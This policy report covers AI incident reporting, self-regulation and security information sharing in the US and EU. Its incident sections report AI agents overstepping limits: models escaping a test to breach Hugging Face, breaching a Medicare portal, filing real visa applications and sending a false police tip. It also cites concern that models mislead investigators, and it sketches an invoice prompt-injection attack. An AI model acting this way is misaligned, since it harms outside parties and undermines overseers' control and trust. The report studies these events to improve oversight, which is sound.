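Frazier also warns that advocates of audited self-regulation may underestimate its recurring failures and the constitutional barriers to it. American courts generally let a private organisation help to regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps the final say. In November 2024, for example, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

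A purely voluntary AI body would avoid the problem because it would exercise no government power, but its members could leave whenever they liked. If Congress made membership compulsory, an agency would have to approve the body's rules and review its most serious penalties. The agency would need AI experts who could tell a sound judgement from a self-interested one. Reviewing a test takes fewer people than running it, so delegation can reduce the number of experts the government needs, though it would still need some.

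### A stock exchange's proposal

Stock exchanges offer another route, because they are also self-regulatory organisations and companies must follow their rules to list shares. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a press release from 1 December, announced proposals that would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. This goes further than the accord, under which auditors report to a committee of the board.

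The SEC has to approve the rules first, after publishing them for comment. The exchange filed its earlier listing standards on 25 June 2019, for example, and the SEC (2019) published them on 12 July. The law gives the SEC up to 240 days after publication to decide, so it may not rule on the AI proposals until the second half of 2027.

Few companies would have to comply even then. The exchange attracted its first two listings, Asana and Twilio, in August 2021, and both kept listings elsewhere, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021). A developer that disliked the AI rules could list on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange instead. The proposal is more useful as a trial, since even a few volunteers would show what an annual AI examination costs and whether investors read the results.

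If requiring AI examinations as a condition of listing worked, Congress could extend the requirement to every exchange. In 2002 it told the SEC to make every exchange require listed companies to have independent audit committees, so exchanges could not compete for listings by dropping the requirement. A similar instruction on AI examinations would cover Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but a developer could still avoid it by staying private.

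## What must be reported when an AI system fails, and to whom?

Auditors and standards committees can learn only from failures that somebody discloses. In 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves which failures to disclose, when, and to whom. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly required them to report an agent that broke out of a test, and by late November no breakout had clearly met the reporting threshold in a state law. The European Union had a reporting duty, but it was unclear whether that duty covered the best-known case.

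### Three incidents and how long the news took

That case began in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the public and to the EU's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. It also published a technical report and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR published its findings in late August, within two months of the breach.

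OpenAI handled a breach in Australia much worse. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

In the third case, which involved no hacking, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application form. It found the real form on the US State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reported that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told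 the department on 8 October, about five months after the first submission. The department processed none of the applications and said that the model had not compromised its systems.

A long delay in reporting can mean a company was slow to notice a failure or slow to admit it, and these problems need different remedies. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A law requiring companies to report within 15 days of discovery would have changed very little. In the Medicare breach, the same deadline would have halved the month-long wait.

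The public may learn of a failure even later than the victims do. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Who has to report what

The main reporting duties differ most in what sets them off:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
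| California's SB 53, in force | "Critical safety incident": mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | DIGIT, the state's new AI office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
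| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | "Serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Regulator in the country where the incident happened | Each member state sets its own |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk, in force | "Serious incident", as above | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
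| US task force's demand of October 2026 | Security incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | The federal government, through a channel still in development | None named |

Illinois has a law much like New York's, with the same 72-hour deadline and start date. Shorter deadlines help only if an event counts as an incident, and the three states define incidents nearly the same way.

The last row is the only one that did not come from a legislature. The White House's Super Intelligence Force issued the demand after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. According to Aydogan, the task force called disclosure a national security obligation and said it was not voluntary. Stan reported that its leaders also warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". But companies need to know what counts as an incident and whom to call before they can comply, and the task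 force began designing a reporting process only after it had made the demand. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The demand has no stated penalty, so that power depends on how much companies fear the administration.

Older reporting laws fill few of these gaps. Data breach laws generally apply when somebody gains access to personal information, and most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose any. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. But the rule needed to put it into effect was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

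CIRCIA also puts the duty to report on the victim. A power company that finds an intruder in its network would have to report the intrusion, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent or which company was running it. The developer has that information, but CIRCIA would not require the developer to provide it unless the developer were a covered operator that suffered an incident.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

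California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance. The statute recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
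- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results when a catastrophic risk becomes reality.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Nobody appears to have been physically injured in the Hugging Face breach, which rules out the first and third. The second seems to fit better, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but only if the risk is that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth would require evidence that the models deceived OpenAI, and a model can sometimes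 escape from a test without deceiving anyone.

The officials' reading therefore seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the law. If a developer loses control of a model that then breaks into another company, the developer does not have to tell the state's emergency office unless somebody gets hurt. New York's law had not taken effect, but its definition is similar and would probably not have required a report either.

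It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but the breach caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and did not obviously infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. LawAI, a law and AI think tank, doubts that the Act required a report. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

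The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models provides a better basis for a reporting duty. Signatories, which include OpenAI, agree to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, update it every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This schedule would also have suited the Medicare case, because a company can alert the government before it finishes investigating and give a full explanation later.

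Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office considered OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The outcome may show whether the Act covers such breaches. If OpenAI is fined over a report it may not have had to make, other developers' lawyers may advise them not to report at all. But if the AI Office accepts an incomplete report without asking questions, developers will learn that they can leave out embarrassing details.

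The October demand would have covered the breach more clearly than any of the other rules, but the task force issued it about three months too late. So at most one legal reporting duty applied to the best-known AI incident of the year, and whether that one applied is disputed.

### The October key practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers many more events than the state laws do. If an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to, that counts as a control incident, even if nobody gets hurt and the agent affects no one outside the company. The breach can happen during development, testing or ordinary use.

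The limits can be "explicit or implicit", which matters because no operator can list everything that an agent must not do. Anthropic may never have told its model not to apply for real visas, but it gave the model a practice form, which implied that limit. The visa applications therefore look like a control incident, although they were not a conventional cyber intrusion and no one has reported any harm from them. The Hugging Face breach also fits the definition, and the Medicare breach almost certainly does if nobody directed the agent to enter the portal.

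The guidance also covers near-misses, where an incident was foreseeable but did not happen. For example, an agent in a practice network might discover a working internet connection and start preparing to use it before a monitor shuts the agent down. The developer loses nothing, and no outsider would know about the event unless it was reported. But it shows that the network was less isolated than its designers thought, which the developer of a similar network would want to know.

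NSA's press release could confuse companies about what counts as a control incident. It describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). A developer that read only this description might leave out every event it had contained within its own systems. The guidance itself includes these events, which are probably the most common kind.

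Three of the ten practices deal with reporting:

- **Coordinate with affected parties.** An affected party may be a company whose server an agent entered or a department that received false applications. The agencies also advise developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them, so that a company that notices a strange agent on its network knows whom to contact.
- **Notify the government.** Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about both incidents and near-misses with NIST, NSA and CISA.
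- **Share information publicly.** This matters most to people whom the developer would never think of contacting, such as a small company that runs its agents in a similar way.

The rest of the guidance affects how useful a report can be. It recommends that developers agree on severity scores in advance, practise reporting in drills, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and find the root cause of each incident. Without a record of what its agent did, a developer can report that something went wrong but not why. The severity scores are unfinished, and the agencies list them as future work. Until companies share a scale, they may rate similar incidents very differently.

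An obvious limitation of the practices is that all ten are voluntary. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objected that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit. The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and victims have no right to insist that they follow it. If a developer decides that a breach was too minor to mention, the victim may never learn that an agent entered its systems and so may never check what the agent took or changed.

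Still, the definitions may matter more than the advice. Legislators who want to lower the threshold in SB 53 can now borrow official wording, and so can insurers and government buyers who want suppliers to report control incidents. The wording would need to be more precise before a court could apply it, because people can reasonably disagree about which actions are "significant" and which risks are "foreseeable".

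### A report is only the beginning

GovAI's main complaint is that current rules do not reliably lead anyone to report incidents, investigate them independently or use them to improve safety. The public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the AI companies themselves, even though some jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

Reporting a failure also does not guarantee an investigation. The EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other. The Hugging Face investigations were voluntary and limited in scope. GovAI says they produced concrete lessons about building safer systems but left important questions unanswered. A company that invites an investigator can also decide which questions the investigator may pursue.

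GovAI makes seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near-misses | Regulators would hear about weaknesses before they cause harm |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Events like the Hugging Face breach would count even though no customer was using the model |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | The company would no longer set the limits of the inquiry |
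| Make agents easier to trace | Victims could find out whose agent entered their systems |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could reconstruct what an agent did |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Companies would have less reason to wait for their lawyers |
| Require plans to fix failures, and check that companies carry them out | Lessons would lead to changes and reach other companies |

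Independent investigation seems the most valuable of these, especially with a duty to keep the evidence. An AI incident may leave only a few weeks of logs on the developer's own servers, and a routine clean-up can delete them. Asking the model for an explanation is a poor substitute. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. They add that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this problem.

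Compulsory reporting of near-misses would be harder to run. A large developer may test its agents millions of times, and in many of those tests an agent will try something it shouldn't. If one test in 10,000 produced a near-miss, a million tests would produce 100. With several developers reporting, there could soon be more reports than anyone has time to read. One solution would be to require individual reports only for near-misses that could have caused serious harm outside the company, and regular counts of the rest. The counts would still show whether a problem was becoming more common.

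From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, leaving out information that would compromise trade secrets or public safety. This is a sensible way to share lessons, but the office may have very little to summarise if the reporting threshold stays where it is.

Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer at LawAI, reached a conclusion similar to GovAI's. At an event on failures to contain AI agents, Arnold said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory ones.

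### Failures that the developer never sees

Almost all these rules require the developer to make the report, which makes less sense when a hospital runs the agent than when the developer does. The hospital may notice that the agent has booked patients into the wrong clinic or sent records to the wrong address, while the developer sees only ordinary traffic, or nothing if the hospital runs the model on its own computers.

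The developer of an open-weight model will almost certainly not know about some failures, because it cannot watch what people do with the copies they download. Matias and Zhang, who study how people and algorithms behave together, therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that build, adapt and use a system. They also argue that the amount of computing power used to train a model, which helps determine whether New York's law applies, is a poor guide to the risk from agents. They would consider how independently an agent acts, what tools it has, and where it is used.

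Their best evidence that smaller models matter is a June 2026 University of Toronto experiment, which showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. This was a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen. But if criminals released a similar worm, the model's developer might learn about it from the news. Victims and security companies would be much better placed to report it early.

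Some laws provide for incident reports from deployers or the public. Once the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the regulator. California's emergency office must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, though it can do little for someone whose case falls below that threshold. After its workshop on incident management, NIST listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

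Requiring every deployer to report failures would be excessive. A shop with five employees cannot be expected to decide whether a chatbot's strange answer was a "control incident", and it could easily spend more time on the form than it lost to the answer. A better approach would be to require reports from deployers in areas such as health care and electricity, where failures can be dangerous and most organisations already report to a regulator, and to give everyone else a short, optional form. Matias and Zhang similarly call for infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting. They also observe that there are no agreed standards for AI incident reports or for the analysis that follows them. Without such standards, a regulator might not realise that a hospital's "software error" and a bank's "agent malfunction" were the same fault in the same model.

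### Punishment against candour

A useful incident report includes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew, and which safeguards did not work. As Hoefer points out, these details would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep reports short and vague and to file them late.

In October, the federal government's Super Intelligence Force warned companies of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. In November, it reportedly advised federal agencies to explicitly limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, because older standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information.

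The evidence for the November advice is weak. Emergent, a company that sells app-building software, attributes it to an administration official who confirmed a closed-door meeting. Its article dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also calls it a Thursday meeting. Even if the account is accurate, advice to agencies would not give companies immunity. Each agency would have to decide whether to follow it, and nothing in the account suggests that it would stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing. A company's lawyers would want to see an agency's written policy before relying on the advice.

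#### What makes a company report?

Threats and protection work together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company discovers its agent has damaged another firm's systems. If it reports the incident, it expects to pay $6 million in fines and $4 million in compensation. If it keeps quiet, the incident may still come to light, with probability *p*, and the company would then pay the same $10 million plus a penalty, F, for hiding it. A company that cared only about money would report if the cost of reporting was lower than *p* × ($10 million + F).

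| Policy | Cost of reporting | Penalty for hiding it | Reporting is cheaper if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty, no protection | $10 million | $1 million | 91% |
| Small penalty, no fines for those who report | $4 million | $1 million | 36% |
| Large penalty, no protection | $10 million | $60 million | 14% |
| Large penalty, no fines for those who report | $4 million | $60 million | 6% |

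The $1 million penalty is California's maximum for one violation. With that penalty alone, the company has enough reason to report only if it is almost certain that somebody will find out. Either a larger penalty or protection from fines makes the company much more willing to report, and the two work best together. The chance of discovery matters just as much, which is another reason to make agents traceable and require developers to keep their logs.

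Protecting companies that report failures also weakens their incentive to prevent harm, as safe harbours for following a standard do, because a company that reports pays $4 million instead of $10 million. The protection should therefore apply to fines but not to victims' compensation. A government could also deny it to companies that have reported the same failure before.

A bill in the US House, the AI Incident Reporting Act, combines the two approaches. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. The bill covers a model's attempts to evade human oversight, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious incidents within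 48 hours.

According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the bill would prohibit using against a developer, in any civil, criminal or administrative case, materials it created only to prepare a report. The bill would also exempt the reports from public disclosure. But the department could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. A report that was 30 days late could therefore cost up to $60 million, the figure in the table above.

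The protection is rightly narrow. It covers what the company writes for the report but does not appear to cover logs and emails that already existed, so a victim could still use those to prove what happened. The bill has a Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, and a Democratic cosponsor, George Whitesides of California. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

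Employees also need protection, since a company usually cannot hide an incident unless they stay silent. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The protection does not cover many other people who might notice a problem first, such as a contractor who reviews an agent's logs.

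#### What aviation does

American aviation has worked on the same problem for 50 years. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly on that approach. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

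The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the collection of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of a dangerous event or a mistake.
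2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the person for details. They then remove names and anything else that could identify the person.
3. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. The anonymous report goes into a public database.
4. If the FAA later finds out by other means that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension. The pilot must have filed the report within 10 days, acted without intent and had no recent violations.

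The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents immediately, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them. It cannot fine anyone, and parties to a lawsuit cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence. AI companies have no federal equivalent of aviation's confidential near-miss reporting, compulsory accident reporting, or independent investigator.

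AI regulators could most easily copy the separation between the people who receive reports and the people who punish. New York has instead made DIGIT responsible for both monitoring incidents and enforcing the law. At federal level, NIST's AI centre could take on NASA's role of receiving reports, since it cannot fine anyone and already handles developers' confidential information. Companies would need to trust that it would not pass their reports to an agency that can fine them. The House bill would let the Commerce Department share reports with other agencies to stop a threat, and the department would also impose the penalties itself.

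The anonymity of aviation reports would be much harder to copy. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year from so many people that "the captain of a passenger jet" reveals almost nothing about who wrote one. Only a few companies train frontier models. If a public database described an agent that escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into a company that hosts AI models, every reader would know whose agent it was. Frontier developers would need protection from penalties more than anonymity. The aviation model is a better fit for nurses, bank staff and others who use AI products, because there are enough of them to remain anonymous.

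Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to report than an AI developer's staff, since the next failure could kill them. The staff usually face no such danger, and the harm may fall on a company they have never heard of. In both aviation and AI, a rise in voluntary reports may mean more dangerous events or just more willingness to report them, so even a very successful reporting system would not show how often AI agents fail.

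## How do companies and governments share security information?

Companies share much of what they know about attacks with one another rather than reporting it to regulators. They do this through exchanges that governments encourage and American law partly protects. These arrangements predate AI agents and suit them poorly. In July 2025, the US government promised a dedicated exchange for AI threats, but it does not appear to have opened one by early December 2026.

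### How an ISAC works

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body through which firms in one sector warn each other about threats. American banks, hospitals, power companies and water utilities all have one. Members usually pay a fee that depends on their size, and many of them compete with each other. Suppose criminals send a bank invoices that contain hidden instructions for its AI assistant:

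1. The bank sends its ISAC the sender's address, the hidden text and a description of what the assistant did.
2. The ISAC's analysts remove the bank's name and other details that could identify it, such as the name of a local supplier. They may merge the report with similar ones.
3. They add a label that limits who may see the warning, and send it to members.
4. Other banks block the sender and try the hidden text on their own assistants.

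Removing companies' names from incident reports works well when an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) has thousands of members, but it would do little to hide the identities of the few frontier developers, because their incidents are easy to recognise.

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which an international association of security teams maintains:

| Label | Who may see the information |
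|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Gate 15's *Weekly Security Sprint EP 173. Information Sharing, Strategies, and AI* (2026) shows that a September 2026 bulletin from the water sector's ISAC and the Environmental Protection Agency carries the last label. The protocol isn't a law, so a member that ignores a label mainly risks losing the other members' trust, unless its membership contract adds a penalty.

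A restrictive label can keep a warning from the company best placed to act on it. Neither AMBER label lets a bank forward the warning to its suppliers, including the developer of its AI assistant. The bank would have to ask the source for permission first, through the ISAC if it doesn't know who the source is.

### What happened to the AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan gave the job of creating an AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's AI centre and the White House's cyber director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Seven months later, in February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that it was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he did not know when the work would be finished (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The government does not seem to have announced any progress since.

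A centre in Florida has the same name as the one that the White House ordered, but it does not appear to be the same organisation. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), a press release, announced the Florida centre, which is based at an association of information-sharing organisations.

In July 2026 the US administration set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the group deals with flaws that advanced AI finds in other software, such as the programs that run a hospital or a power grid. This work is urgent, but it differs from sharing information about attacks on AI systems. A hospital could learn from the group that its records software has a vulnerability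 and still not hear about a new way to hijack its AI assistant.

One difficulty with an AI-ISAC is that AI isn't a sector. A bank that uses AI already belongs to the banking ISAC and may not want to pay for another. An AI-ISAC would probably be most useful as a link between the developers, who can change a model, and the existing ISACs, whose members see how it fails.

### The 2015 Act

Lawyers often advise companies not to share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 answers four of their usual objections. (People call it "CISA 2015", although it has nothing to do with the creation of the agency CISA.)

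| The lawyer's objection | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| Competitors that exchange information may face an antitrust case | Exempts the sharing it authorises from antitrust liability |
| Somebody may sue us for sharing | Protects companies from such claims if they follow its rules |
| A journalist may obtain our warning from the government | Exempts it from federal and state disclosure laws |
| A regulator may use the warning against us | Restricts regulatory use |

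Before sharing information about a threat, a company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to it. Companies get stronger protection from lawsuits if they share through designated Homeland Security channels, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

The Act protects a company when it shares information about a security failure, but it doesn't protect the company from liability for the failure itself. If a bank's carelessness let the hijacked assistant leak customers' records, the customers can still sue over the leak. A lawyer may therefore agree that all four protections apply and still advise the bank to say as little as possible.

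The Act does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A hidden instruction in an invoice probably counts as a threat indicator, because it is evidence of a malicious attempt to get past a system's defences. It is less clear whether a control incident counts if nobody attacked the agent. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, believes the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI. But he also said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the Act would benefit from new definitions for things like distillation attacks.

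#### Two lapses and a series of extensions

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The next extension ran to the end of September, and a spending law then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another short-term spending bill that would extend the Act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). Unless that bill or a similar one becomes law, the Act's protections end at midnight on 11 December.

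The Trump administration and members of both parties want a renewal of several years, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge, won't accept a long renewal unless it also forbids officials to pressure social media companies into restricting speech. His demand has little to do with threat data. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to take over the committee in January, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027.

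The lapses may have done less damage than many people feared. The Congressional Research Service had warned that private exchange and the market for security services "may collapse" without the Act. Daniel saw little change in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting. Companies that already had contracts and procedures probably carried on. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Their members benefit from legal protection whether or not it increases sharing, so the request is weak evidence that the lapses did harm. CISA could test whether sharing fell by comparing what companies sent it before, during and after the six-week lapse.

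### Who actually shares?

The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), the free programme that CISA set up in 2016 to carry out the Act. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment. CISA's system then sends the participant "indicators", such as the address of a malicious website, in a form its equipment can use immediately. Participants can also send indicators to CISA.

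DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these totals:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

One company accounts for most of the apparent recovery in volume in 2024. The company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year, supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. It added more than 4 million to each, so all other participants together supplied at most about 2.3 million. The total may also double-count indicators that appear in both collections. The volume had collapsed in 2022 because a federal participant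 that had shared about 9 million indicators left the programme.

The number of participants is a better guide, though 105 participants may reach far more than 105 organisations because some are ISACs, which can pass the data on to their members. Still, a 65% fall in four years is hard to explain except as a loss of interest. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants.

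Nobody knows how many attacks the programme prevented. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten that replied found it useful, but none of them was a federal agency. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the Act had contributed positively to sharing, based mainly on new procedures and tools. DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information shared. Addresses that criminals have stopped using protect no one, however many are shared. The system costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

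### Why firms keep warnings to themselves

Legal risk can't be the whole explanation, because participation in AIS fell by almost two-thirds while the Act was fully in force. Economists would point to free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing anything.

Suppose there are ten banks. Preparing a warning costs a bank $20,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of the other nine $10,000 when they read it. If every bank shares one warning a year, each spends $20,000 and saves $90,000, a net gain of $70,000. But a bank that only reads the other nine warnings gains the full $90,000. Each bank therefore does better by not sharing, whatever the others do, and if no bank shares, they all gain nothing.

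Legal protection helps only a little. If it cuts the cost of sharing a warning to $5,000, a bank that shares is still $5,000 worse off than if it had kept quiet. If only members who contributed could read the warnings, staying silent would cost a bank $90,000, giving it a strong reason to share. The Cyber Threat Alliance has a similar rule, which requires members to contribute. AIS is free and lets participants receive data without supplying any, which helps small organisations but gives large ones little reason to contribute.

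Apart from free-riding, companies may stay silent because a warning can reveal how their defences work, or make customers think they are less safe than a rival that said nothing. For AI, experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share, according to Bureaucracy Times. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists better sharing of threat information among 16 policy options. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Super Intelligence Force discussed this problem in November, including how it affects banks, energy companies and emergency services, but adopted no new protection.

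Congress could also require some sharing. The Congressional Research Service suggests a mandate might apply to companies that collect threat data from many customers, such as security firms and cloud providers. This is more practical than requiring everyone to share, since a few such companies see a large share of all attacks. But the AIS figures show that one company can easily supply millions of indicators, so a mandate would have to specify what makes an indicator useful.

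### From a researcher's report to a repair deadline

Indicators describe attacks. A separate public system keeps track of the flaws that attackers exploit, and it works well enough for ordinary software that most security teams depend on it. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store scans:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the program's maker and gives it time to prepare a repair.
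2. The maker, or another authorised organisation, gives the flaw a CVE number (for "Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures"), such as CVE-2026-12345. Everyone can then be sure that they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the CVE programme with money from CISA.
3. The maker publishes the repair, and the CVE record lists the affected versions.
4. NIST adds details in its National Vulnerability Database, such as a severity score and a product list that computers can read. A hospital's scanning software uses the list to find out whether the hospital has the flawed version.
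5. If attackers start to use the flaw, CISA adds it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.
6. Civilian federal agencies must then repair it by a deadline. Since a CISA directive of June 2026, that can be as short as three days for the most dangerous flaws.

The directive doesn't bind companies, but many use the catalogue to decide which flaws to fix first. This is sensible because attackers exploit only a small share of the tens of thousands of flaws that receive CVE numbers each year.

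The system is under strain even without AI. In April 2025, CISA extended MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme only hours before it was due to expire. NIST now adds details to only some of the flaws in its database, which Daniel attributes to reduced staff and funding. If an entry lacks the list of affected products, a hospital's scanner may miss the flaw even though it is public.

In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. AI can now find flaws faster than any team of analysts could describe them by hand. They are right to look beyond the database, since faster work at NIST wouldn't help much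 if the records it received were incomplete or the repairs came too late.

### Why AI weaknesses fit the system badly

A larger or faster database would still have trouble with weaknesses in AI models themselves, because the system is built on the assumption that a flaw belongs to a particular version of a product and that its maker can remove it.

| Question | Flaw in ordinary software | Weakness in an AI model |
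|---|---|---|
| Which version has it? | Versions 4.0 to 4.2 | The developer may update an online model without changing its name; an open model may have thousands of modified copies |
| Does the attack work every time? | Usually | Perhaps one time in 20 |
| How severe is it? | Much the same wherever the program runs | Minor in a chatbot, serious in an agent that can pay invoices |
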